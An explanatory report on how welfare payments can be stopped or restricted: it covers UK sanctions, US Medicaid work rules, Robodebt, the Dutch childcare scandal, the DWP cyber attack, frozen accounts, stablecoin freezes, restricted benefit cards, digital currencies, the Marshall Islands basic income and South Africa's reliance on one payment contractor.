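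The American government could act within days because banks, employers and agencies already relied on the death file. Indian officials would first have to connect their payment systems to the voter roll, and the minister's announcement gave opponents a chance to object before officials had linked the two.

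## Conditions, sanctions and automated decisions

A government can stop someone's payment without changing their entry in the register, by deciding that they have broken a condition. This is routine in rich democracies. British officials cut benefits on these grounds 629,249 times in the year to October 2025, affecting 472,983 people (Webster, *Benefit Sanctions Statistics*, 2026).

### From a missed appointment to a missed payment

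These cuts, known as sanctions, affect people who claim Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for working-age adults. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs it. Roughly a quarter of the 8.4 million Universal Credit claimants must look for or prepare for work, and the others generally don't risk sanctions.

If the welder in the earlier examples lived in Britain, she and an official called a work coach would agree a "claimant commitment", which might require her to apply for jobs and attend regular appointments. The work coach would monitor whether she kept to it. If she missed an appointment, officials would ask whether she had a good reason. A medical emergency would probably count, but according to DWP's *The Impact of Benefit Sanctions on Employment Outcomes* (2023) there is no fixed list, so officials judge each case. If they found that she had broken the commitment, they would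 cut her payment. She could ask DWP to reconsider and then appeal to an independent tribunal.

Most sanctions are classed as "low level", but they are harsher than the name suggests. The department withholds the money until the claimant does what she failed to do, and then for another 7, 14 or 28 days. Public Law Project's *Sanctionable Failures* (2025) examined casework on 119 sanctions in Birmingham and Coventry. According to Webster, the median sanction at the two lowest levels lasted 36 days, eight days longer than the fixed term for a medium-level sanction.

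If a 36-day sanction stopped the welder's whole transfer, she would spend about $1,200 of her $2,000 savings on subsistence. A second such sanction soon afterwards would leave her about $400 short. More than 112,000 British claimants received at least two sanctions that year.

Amnesty International UK counts 67,600 sanctions in January 2026, up from a January average of 46,821 in 2022–2024. The department records about 90% of sanctions as penalties for missing or not taking part in an interview, but Webster suspects that staff sometimes choose this reason because it is the easiest to prove. If so, the records don't reliably show why officials cut payments, and someone checking them for political or ethnic bias could easily miss it.

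In the Birmingham and Coventry casework, 36 cases went beyond the department's own review and reached a conclusion, and the tribunal upheld the sanction in only five. These claimants had advisers and probably stronger cases than most, so the 86% of sanctions not upheld cannot be taken as the share of all sanctions that are wrong. The department has never published appeal figures for the current version of Universal Credit, so outsiders cannot estimate the true share.

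### Whether sanctions get people into work

The department's study compared sanctioned and unsanctioned claimants who started on Universal Credit in the group that must search hardest for work. Sanctioned claimants left the benefit sooner, but more of them left without any wages from an employer. After leaving the work-search group, they earned £34 a month less over six months than unsanctioned claimants.

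That £34 depends heavily on statistical adjustments. Before their claims, sanctioned people earned an average of £162 a month and the others £349. Afterwards the averages were £396 and £494, so the unadjusted gap narrowed. The study adjusts for such differences, but DWP acknowledges in its *Benefit sanctions evaluation context note, 6 April 2023* (2023) that the methods can't account for them fully.

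The study also leaves out deterrence, which is the department's main reason for sanctions. A claimant who attends every appointment because she fears a sanction never appears in the data as sanctioned. British trials cited in the study found that conditions backed by sanctions moved people into work faster. In a National Audit Office review of 13 publications, mostly about unemployment insurance in other European countries, 12 found that a sanction made people more likely to leave benefits for work. All four publications that covered earnings found that earnings fell. This suggests that sanctions can get people into work sooner but in worse-paid jobs.

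The department withheld its study because it thought the results would mislead people, and published it after several freedom of information requests and three decisions by the information regulator. When a member of the House of Lords asked in late 2025 for a recent assessment of sanctions, the minister pointed to that same study, a draft from 2023, according to Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2025).

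### Losing a benefit over a form

A recipient can meet every condition and still lose her benefit because she didn't prove it. If she misses a letter or can't upload a payslip, the agency can close her case without finding her ineligible. Herd and Moynihan (2018), in *Administrative Burden*, divide the burdens of dealing with an agency into learning the rules, complying with them and coping with the stress and stigma.

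Small details of a reporting rule make a large difference to who loses benefits. Suppose a recipient must file a report every month and has a 5% chance of failing to get each one through. If a single missed report ends her benefit, she has a 46% chance of losing it within a year. If it takes three missed reports, her chance is 2%. But if a recipient struggles with the website and has a 20% chance of missing each report, her chance of losing the benefit is 44% even under the three-report rule. Extra chances therefore protect people who slip up occasionally much better than people who find the process hard every time.

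In 2018 Arkansas became the first US state to attach a work requirement to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Medicaid pays for care rather than handing out cash, but officials can cut it off by the same steps as a cash benefit. Adults aged 30 to 49 had to work or do other approved activities for 80 hours a month, or qualify for an exemption. Those who had to report did so online. Anyone who failed to comply for three months in a calendar year lost coverage until the next year. By early 2019 the state had removed 18,000 people, most of whom had never submitted a report.

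*Medicaid Work Requirements In Arkansas* (2020) reports a telephone survey by Sommers, Chen and colleagues of 8,661 low-income adults before, during and after the work requirements. They compared Arkansans aged 30 to 49 with other age groups in the state, and checked whether the gap had changed in the same way in Kentucky, Louisiana and Texas. Coverage through Medicaid or a related insurance marketplace fell by 13.2 percentage points relative to these comparison groups, and the share without insurance rose by 7.1 points. Employment didn't increase over 18 months.

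There was little room for it to increase, because more than 95% of the target group already met the requirement or should have been exempt. Yet in August 2018 the state counted 27% of the people under the rule as non-compliant. The two figures don't cover exactly the same people, but together they suggest that at least four in five of those findings were wrong.

Only 15% of the people contacted answered the survey, which weakens its findings. But *The Impact of Arkansas Medicaid Work Requirements on Coverage and Employment* (2025), which used a much larger national survey, also found no sign that employment rose.

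A federal judge halted the rule in spring 2019, and most of the coverage losses had reversed by the end of that year. Some of the harm lasted longer. In a survey, half of the Arkansans in the age group who had lost coverage for any reason in the previous year reported serious problems paying medical debt, and 64% had delayed taking medicines because of the cost. More than 70% of the Arkansans surveyed were still unsure whether the rule was in force.

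### The 2025 US budget law

Congress has since extended work requirements to most of the country. From 1 January 2027, adults aged 19 to 64 covered by Medicaid's expansion to more low-income people must show that they work, volunteer or take part in a work programme for 80 hours a month, study at least half-time, or earn at least $580 a month. Exemptions cover parents of children up to 13, pregnant women, and people who are disabled or medically frail. Salcedo (2026) reports in *Medicaid's work rule is due January 1* that the rule applies in 43 states and Washington, D.C., and covers about 20 million people.

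In November the administration offered states a grace period. States that accept it must still check whether people comply, but they don't have to cut anyone off before July. They have until 11 December 2026 to decide, and about a dozen had said by late November that they would use the extra time, according to ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026). Iowa refused the grace period and planned to start on 1 December. In October a federal judge struck down an extra test for people claiming to be medically frail. Four other states are suing for the right to decline the rule altogether, and the Democrats who take control of Congress in January want to reverse the rule.

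Supporters of Medicaid work rules expect them to lift people out of poverty and save the federal government $325 billion over ten years, according to Connecticut Public's *In Nebraska, Americans begin to lose Medicaid under Trump's work rules* (2026). Those aims are compatible only if recipients leave Medicaid because they have found better jobs. But the Congressional Budget Office expects 5.3 million more uninsured people by 2034, according to Fortune's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026).

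Nebraska started its Medicaid work rule months early. *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid* (Galewitz, 2026) finds the same problem in the early data as in Arkansas. Eli McCreary, a Nebraskan with kidney cancer, says he cancelled a scan after a hospital told him he was uninsured and a call centre blamed the work rule. The state says his coverage never lapsed and that it never applied the rule to him. If both accounts are true, confusion about the rule was enough to keep him from using coverage he still had.

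The same law tightened an existing work requirement in SNAP, which helps people buy groceries. Participation fell from 41.7 million people in June 2025 to 35.9 million in August 2026, faster than forecasters had expected. In Arizona it fell by about half, which state officials blamed on their own difficulties applying the new rules.

Better data could remove some of the paperwork. Dan Brillman, the federal official in charge of Medicaid, says people shouldn't have to produce documents when a state can confirm their work or exemption from its own records. That would help an employee whose wages already appear in a database more than someone who looks after a parent or gets paid in cash.

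### Conditions that achieve their aims

Some conditions do change behaviour, and the best evidence concerns schooling. Mexico's Progresa programme, which began in 1997, paid poor rural families if their children attended school regularly. The government first introduced it in randomly chosen villages. Schultz (2004), in *School Subsidies for the Poor*, found that it raised enrolment after primary school by about 15 percentage points for girls and 6.5 for boys.

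Progresa can't show how much of this came from the condition and how much from the money. Baird, McIntosh and Özler (2011) separated the two in *Cash or Condition?*, an experiment with teenage girls and young women in Malawi. Some received money only if they attended school, some received it unconditionally, and a third group got nothing. Unconditional cash reduced dropping out only 43% as much as conditional cash did, so the condition kept more girls in school. But teenage pregnancy and marriage were much less common in the unconditional group, entirely because of girls who kept receiving money after leaving school. Under the condition, girls who dropped out lost the money, and they seem to have needed it badly.

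*Turning a Shove into a Nudge?* (Benhassine and colleagues, 2015) found that in Morocco, just describing a payment as help with education raised school participation a lot, and making the payment conditional on attendance brought no further gain. A government that wants more children in school may therefore not need to threaten anyone's income, though this evidently varies between countries.

### How Robodebt invented debts

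An agency that puts a mistaken rule into software can make the same error in every case at once, whereas a careless caseworker can wrong only the people whose files she handles. Australia used software with such a rule between 2015 and 2019, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt.

Australian benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight. To look for overpayments, the government took people's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26, and treated the result as their earnings for every fortnight. This was correct only for people who earned the same amount every fortnight.

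Take a woman who worked for half the year at A$2,000 a fortnight, then lost her job and claimed A$600 a fortnight for the other half. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. She earned nothing while she was claiming, so she was entitled to the full amount. Averaging spreads her A$26,000 over the whole year, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight, and the calculated overpayment is

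13 × 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$5,850

She has told the truth and followed the rules, and the government now demands A$5,850 from her.

Officials had long used tax data to select cases for checking, but they normally asked employers for the details before raising a debt. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier. If they didn't reply, the government kept the averaged figure. It could recover the money from their current benefits or tax refunds, so it could still collect from people who had found work.

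The government raised more than A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people, and collected roughly A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was inconsistent with the law. From 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, set aside several of these debts as unlawful. The department neither appealed nor applied Carney's reasoning to anyone else, so each ruling helped only one person and the software went on producing debts for others.

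In a court case in November 2019, the government conceded that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, and in 2020 it promised refunds. A royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report. In September 2025, ten years after the first trials, the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million. The damage came from dividing annual income by 26 to estimate fortnightly earnings, which did not require artificial intelligence.

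### The Dutch childcare benefit scandal

In the Netherlands, the harm came from a harsh reading of the law combined with software that chose whom to investigate. The tax authority paid working parents a childcare benefit on condition that they paid part of the cost themselves. If parents couldn't prove they had paid their full share, officials often reclaimed the whole year's benefit. A family that received €10,000 and fell €200 short on its own share could have to repay the full €10,000.

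From 2013 the authority also used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. Amnesty International (2021), in *Xenophobic Machines*, found that the model treated not having Dutch citizenship as a risk factor. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, but their review was a weak check on the model because the software did not show them the reason for a score.

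The national ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017 over hundreds of families whose benefits it had stopped in 2014. The highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. After a damning parliamentary inquiry, the government resigned in January 2021. Early estimates put the number of wronged parents at about 26,000, but by 2025 the authorities had recognised around 40,000 and were still processing compensation claims.

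Both scandals took years to correct, far longer than the welder's savings would last. In both, the courts or officials who could have stopped the error early let it continue.

### Conditions in an economy without jobs

If machines did all the work, nobody could justify a work test as a way of getting people into jobs. The test would cost money to run and would punish people for failing to find jobs that didn't exist. Recipients' votes might also protect them from conditions, as they might from a general cut in payments. Only about two million people in Britain can receive a Universal Credit sanction today, but without jobs nearly every voter might be at risk of one.

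There are also reasons to expect conditions to survive but apply to conduct other than paid work. Many people think that those who receive public money should give something back. The economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a "participation income" in 1996 for people who work, study, care for others or volunteer, partly because he thought voters would reject an unconditional payment. The new Medicaid rule already accepts volunteering and study, so a legislature could keep the rule even if no jobs remained by removing work from the list of accepted activities.

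Governments also attach conditions unrelated to jobs. Progresa required school attendance and health checks, and since 2016 Australia has withheld some family payments from parents who don't have their children vaccinated. Officials could also set conditions on protesting, voting or what people buy. The department defends sanctions by arguing that the threat makes people comply, and that argument applies to any behaviour the payer can observe. The threat would work better on people without wages. Much of what limits conditions today is the cost of staff to monitor them, which software could cut.

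The second argument seems stronger because it describes what governments already do. Voting protects people only against conditions that would burden most voters. A majority that sends its children to school and avoids protests loses nothing by supporting a rule that penalizes people who don't, and might save some money.

A universal unconditional payment would remove much of the power that conditions and sanctions give the state. Recipients would have no work coach, file no monthly reports and face no findings of breach. Since everyone would receive the same amount whatever they earned, Robodebt's software would have had no overpayments to calculate, and Dutch parents would not have had to prove their childcare costs.

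Officials would still decide who belonged on the register, and they could automate those decisions as badly as Australian officials automated theirs. Courts and agencies might still deduct fines or alleged debts from payments. Disabled people would probably need more than the standard amount, so they would still have to undergo medical assessments and fill in forms when everyone else no longer had to.

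A legislature could also add a condition later. The agency would already have everyone's name and account number, so to enforce it the agency would need only a list of the people who had broken the condition.

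## Payment networks, frozen accounts and limits on spending

Even if an agency approves a payment and sends it on time, the recipient may be unable to buy food with it. The money travels from the agency to the shop over a payment rail, a network of banks, cards, apps or ledgers. The organisations that run these networks can stop a payment without having any say over who deserves a benefit.

### Who can block a payment

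If the welder from the earlier examples buys $40 of groceries with a debit card, the purchase depends on five layers, which may belong to five different organisations.

The issuer backs the money. Central banks issue banknotes, banks owe customers their balances, and companies issue stablecoins, which are private tokens pegged to a currency. The ledger records who holds how much, and whoever controls it can refuse to move $40 from a welder's balance to a shop's. The provider of her account or wallet can lock her out while her balance stays intact. An identity check, such as a PIN or a face scan, can reject her. Finally, the shop, its bank or the card network can decline the sale.

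A central bank digital currency (CBDC) is electronic money that the central bank itself owes to the holder. It differs from older forms of money mainly in who controls the ledger:

| Form of money | Issuer | Who controls the ledger | Who can block one person | Limits on purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Central bank | There is none | Shops that refuse cash | None |
| Bank transfer | Her bank | Her bank | The bank, or a court or government instructing it | Rare |
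| Benefit card | A bank or contractor | The same bank or contractor | The agency, the contractor, the card network or the shop | Common |
| Stablecoin | A company | Many computers running a blockchain | The issuer, the wallet provider, or the exchange that turns tokens into cash | Possible |
| CBDC | Central bank | Usually the central bank | The central bank or the wallet provider | Possible unless the law forbids them |

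Cash looks safest in this table, but only once the recipient has it. In Andhra Pradesh, officials stole wages that the government paid in cash, and on remote islands cash can take weeks to arrive.

Splitting the welder's income among five payers made it much less likely that she would lose everything. Splitting one payment among five layers has the opposite effect, because every layer has to work. If each layer independently has a 1% chance of blocking her, the chance that the payment fails is

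1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

If she can also collect the same money through a second, separate payment route with the same failure rate, she gets nothing only when both fail, which happens about 0.24% of the time. Separate layers therefore protect her only if she can bypass the one that fails. That is harder when one contractor runs several layers, as South Africa's former payment contractor did.

### The attack on Britain's benefits department

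After a cyber attack in November 2026, one layer failed while the others kept working. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state pensions as well as Universal Credit, detected an intrusion on 26 November. It took online services down as a precaution and said that regular payments would continue as normal, according to its *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* (2026).

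The shutdown affected almost all of the UK's pensions and benefits systems (The Irish Times, *'Cyber incident' knocks almost all UK pensions and benefits systems offline*, 2026). Universal Credit claimants couldn't open the online journals in which they report changes and receive messages (Inquisitr, *DWP confirms cyber attack as Universal Credit portal stays down*, 2026). Most payments still seem to have arrived. The Department for Work and Pensions normally makes about 2.5 million a day, worth roughly £1.3 billion (Guardian reporting quoted in Bureau of AI, *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services*).

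The department hasn't published a technical explanation. The most likely one is that it sends payment instructions to banks from systems that don't depend on the portal, so existing claimants don't need to log in to be paid. If claimants had to open an app and scan their faces to release each payment, the same precaution would have stopped £1.3 billion in payments a day.

The separation wasn't perfect. Bureau of AI also mentions claimants who reported missed or late payments, and says the government moved 600 civil servants onto the phone lines. On 1 December, the MP Steve Darling asked for a daily count of missed payments (UK Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026). Without such a count, it is hard to tell scattered delays from a larger failure.

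New claimants were at the greatest risk, because someone who lost her job on the day of the attack had no regular payment to rely on and couldn't apply online. Citizens Advice's *If you’ve been affected by the DWP cyber attack* told people to try every day and record each attempt, since they could ask for most claims to be backdated. Three disability benefits can't be backdated, so people had to claim those by phone and, if nobody answered, record how long they waited.

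The department also promised not to sanction anyone for missing a requirement because of the attack. Otherwise the portal's failure would have put many claimants in breach, and their payments would have stopped after all a few weeks later. Universal Credit accounts were back online by 3 December, though the department warned that access might be intermittent (Peters, 2026, *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption*).

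The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that the attackers behind a cyberattack on the British government had used AI. According to *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026), the government did not explain how they had used it or name a suspect. It had found no evidence that personal data was stolen, though some of the affected systems held such data. An attacker who reached the payment files could do far more harm than one who forced a portal offline, and better attack tools make that a more realistic worry.

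### Canada's frozen accounts

In February 2022 Canada's government froze the bank accounts of people involved in a protest. Truckers and others opposed to Covid rules had occupied central Ottawa, and similar protests had blocked border crossings. The government declared a public order emergency on 14 February. An order made the next day required banks to stop dealing with anyone who took part in the prohibited assemblies or helped to fund them.

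The banks needed no court order to freeze accounts, and the government protected them from lawsuits if they complied in good faith. Police gave them names, and the banks also had to check their own customers. The banks froze roughly 280 accounts holding about C$8 million. They had begun releasing the accounts by the time the government ended the emergency on 23 February.

The freeze was meant to persuade people to leave, so it is a case of a democratic government using access to money as leverage over protesters. It is harder to say whether it worked, because police were clearing the streets by force in the same week. The order targeted an occupation the government had declared illegal, which is different from punishing an opinion. But the banks couldn't freeze only the protester's half of a joint account, so spouses who had stayed at home lost access to their money too.

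A public inquiry under Justice Paul Rouleau concluded in 2023, with some reluctance, that the government had met the legal test for an emergency. He criticised the lack of a proper way for people to get off the list. But in January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that declaring the emergency had been unreasonable and beyond the government's legal powers. He also found that the financial order violated the constitutional protection against unreasonable search and seizure, because nobody had to meet an objective standard before freezing an account. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld his decision in January 2026.

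The rulings should make a future government more cautious, but the first came almost two years after the banks had unfrozen the accounts, too late to help a family that needed groceries in February 2022. The welder in the earlier model could survive for two months on $2,000 of savings. If the bank freezes the account that holds those savings, she has only the cash in her purse.

### Sanctions that reach across borders

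Unlike the Canadian protesters, whose own government froze their accounts, judges of the International Criminal Court in The Hague lost access to ordinary payments because of a foreign government's decision. In 2025 the United States sanctioned judges and prosecutors at the court, mainly over the court's investigations of Israeli leaders and American personnel. By December the sanctions list included eight judges.

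US sanctions forbid American people and companies, including Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and Amazon, to do business with anyone on the list. A European bank isn't directly bound, but it may close a sanctioned person's account to avoid losing access to dollars. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, told Le Monde that American companies had closed his accounts and that Expedia had cancelled his booking for a hotel in France. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, told the Associated Press that she had lost her credit cards.

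The judges kept their jobs and salaries, so they avoided destitution, but they still lost the use of their cards. Their experience matters for welfare payments because a government can depend on a foreign payment network without thinking about it. If the Netherlands paid a basic income onto Visa cards, the US government could stop a Dutch resident from spending it, even if every Dutch official wanted her to have it. Paying into a domestic account would be safer, provided the bank didn't restrict the account out of fear of US penalties.

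### How a stablecoin issuer freezes a token

Tether and Circle, which issue the largest stablecoins, USDT and USDC, can freeze any holder's tokens, even though those tokens are on a blockchain.

A stablecoin is a program running on a blockchain. It keeps a table of addresses, which work like account numbers, with the balance at each one, and a list of blocked addresses. The program rejects transfers from any address on that list. Only someone with the issuer's administrative key can add an address to it. The holder of a blocked address still has her own key and can see her balance, but she can't move it. Tether, a stablecoin issuer, can also destroy blocked tokens and issue new ones to somebody else, such as a theft victim.

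In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency comes from, and Circle froze more than $75,000 of its stablecoin, USDC, at the sanctioned addresses. The GENIUS Act, a 2025 US law, requires stablecoin issuers to be able to block and freeze tokens when legally required. This power is useful against thieves, but a welder paid in USDC would depend on Circle much as she depends on a bank, and she might find it harder to reach a person who could correct a mistake.

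A stablecoin could still help someone on a hostile ministry's blacklist when all the local banks enforce it, if the stablecoin's issuer is abroad and doesn't. She would also need a shop that accepts the token or an exchange willing to turn it into cash.

### Making money work only for certain purchases

Freezing stops all of a person's spending, whereas purpose-limited money stops only some of it. Engineers can build the restriction into different layers.

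The simplest way to limit spending is to make the card work only at the terminals of approved shops. A second method uses merchant category codes, the four-digit numbers card networks use to classify businesses. Code 5921 covers shops that sell alcohol to take away, and 7995 covers betting, so a card issuer can decline every sale with those codes. Neither method can allow bread but block wine in the same supermarket basket. For that, the till has to compare each barcode with a list of permitted products, as American shops do for WIC, a food programme for mothers and young children.

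With programmable money, spending restrictions are built into the token or the ledger. A digital coin might carry the rule "only food, only in this district, only until 31 March", and software would check it whenever anyone tried to spend the coin. Officials wouldn't need an agreement with each shop, and could change the rule for millions of people overnight.

All of these methods leave the recipient's balance untouched, so the harm is easy to underestimate. Suppose the government puts 80% of the welder's $1,125 onto a card that she can't use to withdraw cash, leaving her with $900 on the card and $225 in cash. If her landlord charges $400 and accepts only cash, she is $175 short on rent despite the money on her card. She could buy groceries for a neighbour in exchange for cash, but the neighbour will probably want a discount. The electrician wouldn't have this problem because she would pay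 the same landlord out of her wages.

### Australia's BasicsCard and Cashless Debit Card

Australia has tested restricted cards more thoroughly than almost any other rich country. In 2007 the federal government began "income management" in Aboriginal communities in the Northern Territory, as part of an intervention it justified by citing reports of child abuse. It set aside half of people's regular benefits for essentials such as food and rent. From 2008 most of this money went onto the BasicsCard, which worked only at approved shops that agreed not to accept it for alcohol, tobacco, pornography or gambling. Parliament suspended the country's racial discrimination law to impose the scheme on Aboriginal communities.

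The main evaluation was Bray, Gray, Hand and Katz's *Evaluating New Income Management in the Northern Territory* (2014), which combined surveys with administrative and sales data. They found no substantial evidence that the later, broader version of the scheme had changed how people spent their money or improved their children's lives. The scheme seemed to have made many people more dependent on the welfare system. Some people liked the card, especially those who had volunteered for it, and a few said it helped them refuse relatives who asked for money.

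*Unintended consequences of welfare reform* (Doyle, Schurer and Silburn, 2022) examines the original rollout of income management. Because the government introduced the policy in one community after another, the study could compare babies born in places that already had it with babies born in places that did not yet. Babies exposed to the policy before birth weighed less on average. One possible reason is that families had trouble getting at their money while officials set up the system. This is better evidence of cause and effect than a survey, but much of the rollout took place before the BasicsCard existed, so the findings are more relevant to restricting income than to the card.

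The Cashless Debit Card followed in 2016, first in Ceduna in South Australia and the East Kimberley in Western Australia. The government paid 80% of most working-age benefits onto the card, which a private company, Indue, issued on the Visa network. People could use it at most shops that took cards, but not to buy alcohol, gamble or withdraw cash.

In an early evaluation by ORIMA Research (2017), 41% of participants who drank alcohol said they were drinking less often. But 32% of participants said the card had made their lives worse, while 23% said it had made them better. People whose income the government controls may tell a government-funded interviewer what they think the government wants to hear. Australia's National Audit Office concluded in 2018 that the department's monitoring was too weak to show whether social harm had fallen.

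A second evaluation, by the University of Adelaide in 2021, again found reports of less drinking, but the researchers couldn't separate the card's effect from other local measures. A new government abolished the card and let most participants leave from October 2022. Some people in the Northern Territory and elsewhere remained on income management, and from 2023 the government offered a newer card there, the SmartCard.

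Neither card gives much reason to think that restricting how people spend money reliably improves their lives. The cards had more mixed results as instruments of control. They stopped many purchases at the till, though people found ways round them, and it took a change of government to remove the second card. The cards began with places and groups that had little political weight, and most Australian voters never had to use one.

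### Digital rupees, roubles and euros

In February 2026 Indian ministers launched pilots of programmable money for food, first in Gujarat and then in Puducherry. The government pays its food subsidy into recipients' digital wallets in digital rupees, the central bank's electronic currency, which they can spend only on their food entitlement at authorised shops. This leaves a clear record of which shop redeemed whose subsidy, and could make the money harder to divert. It won't stop a dealer from handing over four kilos of grain and claiming payment for five, a kind of theft that fingerprint checks also failed to stop in Jharkhand.

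Russia is using its digital currency more broadly for state payments. The government allowed the digital rouble to be used for some federal spending from October 2025 and for federal spending in general from January 2026. A 2025 law required the largest banks to offer digital-rouble accounts and large retailers to accept the currency from 1 September 2026. Individuals can choose whether to receive their money in digital roubles. Banks provide the apps, but the central bank runs the platform that holds every wallet.

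Russian authorities could already order banks to freeze someone's account, so the digital rouble adds less to that power than its critics sometimes suggest. The larger change is that one institution would hold the ledger for all its users, so the authorities would not have to persuade or compel dozens of banks. This would matter less if people could still be paid in other ways. But the digital rouble could start out voluntary and later become hard to avoid, as happened with Aadhaar, India's digital identity system.

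Article 24 of the European Commission's 2023 proposal states that "the digital euro shall not be programmable money." The proposal defines programmable money as units with built-in logic that stops them from being fully interchangeable, so a euro that buys only food would break the rule. The proposal does allow conditional payments, in which ordinary euros move automatically once the payer's conditions are met, such as when a train company refunds a passenger for a delay.

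EU governments agreed on their position on the proposal in December 2025, and the European Central Bank has been preparing for a possible launch in 2029. The ban would be valuable because it keeps spending restrictions out of the currency itself. But it wouldn't stop a welfare agency from paying benefits onto a restricted card, as Australia did with ordinary dollars, or from making next month's payment depend on what the recipient bought this month. Protecting recipients from these practices would also require a rule about welfare payments.

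### The Marshall Islands' basic income

In November 2025, the Marshall Islands, a Pacific country whose citizens live across 24 atolls and single islands, launched ENRA, which is now the closest thing to a national universal basic income. Every citizen living in the country can receive it, regardless of income or work, and people can choose how the money is sent to them.

ENRA pays about $200 a quarter, or $800 a year, according to *Beyond Cash*, an essay by Nematova and Ryu for the UN Development Programme. That helps with food or school costs in a place with high prices, but nobody could live on it. ENRA therefore can't show how people behave when a transfer is their only income.

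The money comes from a trust fund set up under the Compact of Free Association, the country's agreement with the United States. The budget for the first year was $26 million, according to Island Times (2026). Four equal payments would be $6.5 million each. Shared among the 33,000 people who received the first one, that is about $197, and officials did pay slightly over $200. They then expected around 37,000 people in March 2026, and so a payment of about

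$6,500,000 / 37,000 ≈ $176

Enrolment kept growing, but the payment had risen instead of falling by August, when 40,714 people received $215.85 each, about $8.8 million in total. Either the government had divided the year's money unevenly or it had obtained more.

Recipients can choose a bank deposit, a paper cheque or a phone wallet called Lomalo. The wallet holds USDM1, a digital bond that the government issues in US dollars and backs with US Treasury bills. Supporters hope the wallet will reach outer islands that have waited weeks for cheques or shipments of cash.

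The trust fund's rules limit the choice of payment method by allowing only bank deposits and cheques. In March the social security administration therefore had to write a cheque for each wallet user, convert it into USDM1, and keep a copy of the voided cheque for the auditors. The finance minister, David Paul, had asked the United States to amend the rules. As the funder, the United States can decide which payment methods are available to every recipient, although it plays no part in choosing who is eligible.

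Accounts of the wallet's use conflict. In *World's First OnChain Disbursement of Universal Basic Income*, the Stellar Development Foundation announced that the scheme had paid a basic income over a blockchain for the first time anywhere. The foundation supports the Stellar blockchain, on which USDM1 runs, and gave a multimillion-dollar grant to develop USDM1. But Bryan Edejer, who heads the social security administration, told Island Times that his agency made no payments to the wallet in the first round because the company had joined late. He expected about 100 wallet users in the second round, or one in 370 recipients. Edejer's account seems more reliable, since his office sends the payments.

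There is no published count for later rounds. The *USDM1* listing on DefiLlama, a site that tracks blockchain assets, shows only $1.2 million of the bond in circulation, and $1.02 million of that is in a single trading service. The remaining $180,000 would cover August-sized payments to about 830 people, or 2% of recipients. This is a rough guide at best, because it leaves out anyone who had already spent or cashed out their tokens.

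The wallet also depends on more organisations than a cheque does. The government issues the bond with a private partner, M1X Global, Stellar keeps the ledger, and Crossmint supplies the wallet's technology. M1X Global's press release in City AM, *M1X Global Announces Public Launch and Oversubscribed $3 Million Angel Round*, promotes the bond as an instant way to pay citizens. According to DefiLlama, anyone can hold the bond, but creating or redeeming it requires an identity check. In March, wallet users could send money only to other approved participants and couldn't yet withdraw cash directly. A few local businesses were testing the system, so people could have received their basic income in seconds but had few or no places to spend it.

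In 2018, the International Monetary Fund had warned the country about an earlier plan for a cryptocurrency that would have been legal tender alongside the dollar. It thought the likely costs outweighed the benefits and urged the government to reconsider. The country could have lost its last banking relationship for US dollar payments, because the foreign bank might fear money laundering. That would have cut off even people who had never used the cryptocurrency. USDM1 is a safer design because it is a dollar bond backed by Treasury bills, but a country with so few banking links still has to satisfy foreign banks' concerns.

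On 2 December 2026 the Marshall Islands government announced that US regulators had declared the registration of its USDM1 bond effective, according to FinWave Japan's *マーシャル諸島、利付の米国債担保オンチェーン国債USDM1のSEC登録が有効と発表* (2026). This should make it easier for financial firms to use the bond as collateral and may help make transfers from abroad cheaper. For people on outer atolls, it matters more whether the local shop accepts the digital wallet and whether they can go back to cheques if it doesn't.

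## Private companies as operators of identity and payment

If the Marshall Islands' digital wallet fails, the government can still send cheques. If a government lets one company build its only way of paying people, it has no such fallback, and the company gains power over the government as well as over recipients.

A welfare agency can become dependent on a payment company without anyone planning it, which specialists call vendor lock-in. The company enrols the recipients, so it holds the fingerprints and account details that a rival would need, and its cards may work only in its own machines. To replace it, the agency would have to enrol millions of people again and issue new cards while still paying everyone on time.

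Suppose a rival offers to run a country's payments for $80 million a year. Switching to the rival would cost $60 million, or $12 million a year over a five-year contract. The current company can therefore charge up to $92 million a year before the government would save money by switching.

A government can bear that expense, but running out of time is worse. If moving to a rival takes 18 months and the contract ends in two weeks, the government must either keep the present company, whatever the rival charges, or stop paying people. South Africa got into that position in 2017.

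### How South Africa came to depend on one company

In February 2012 the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) hired Cash Paymaster Services (CPS), part of the technology group Net1, to pay social grants nationwide for five years. These grants support children, disabled people and people over 60. *Social Grants* (James, Neves and Torkelson, 2020) puts the number of people on grants at 18 million, compared with 10 million wage earners, so the country already relies on transfers far more than most.

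CPS took recipients' fingerprints and opened nearly 10.5 million bank accounts for them. Its cards worked without electricity or an internet connection, and nobody lived more than 5 km from one of its 10,000 paypoints, according to the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Locked In!*. But only Net1's equipment could read the cards' chips.

In 2013 the Constitutional Court ruled that SASSA had awarded the contract unlawfully. SASSA hadn't verified CPS's claimed black economic empowerment credentials, and an unclear notice about biometric checks had left only one bidder in the second stage. Stopping the contract at once would have stopped the grants, so in 2014 the court let it run while SASSA either found a new contractor or prepared to pay people itself by 31 March 2017. In November 2015 SASSA promised to pay the grants itself, and the court ended its supervision.

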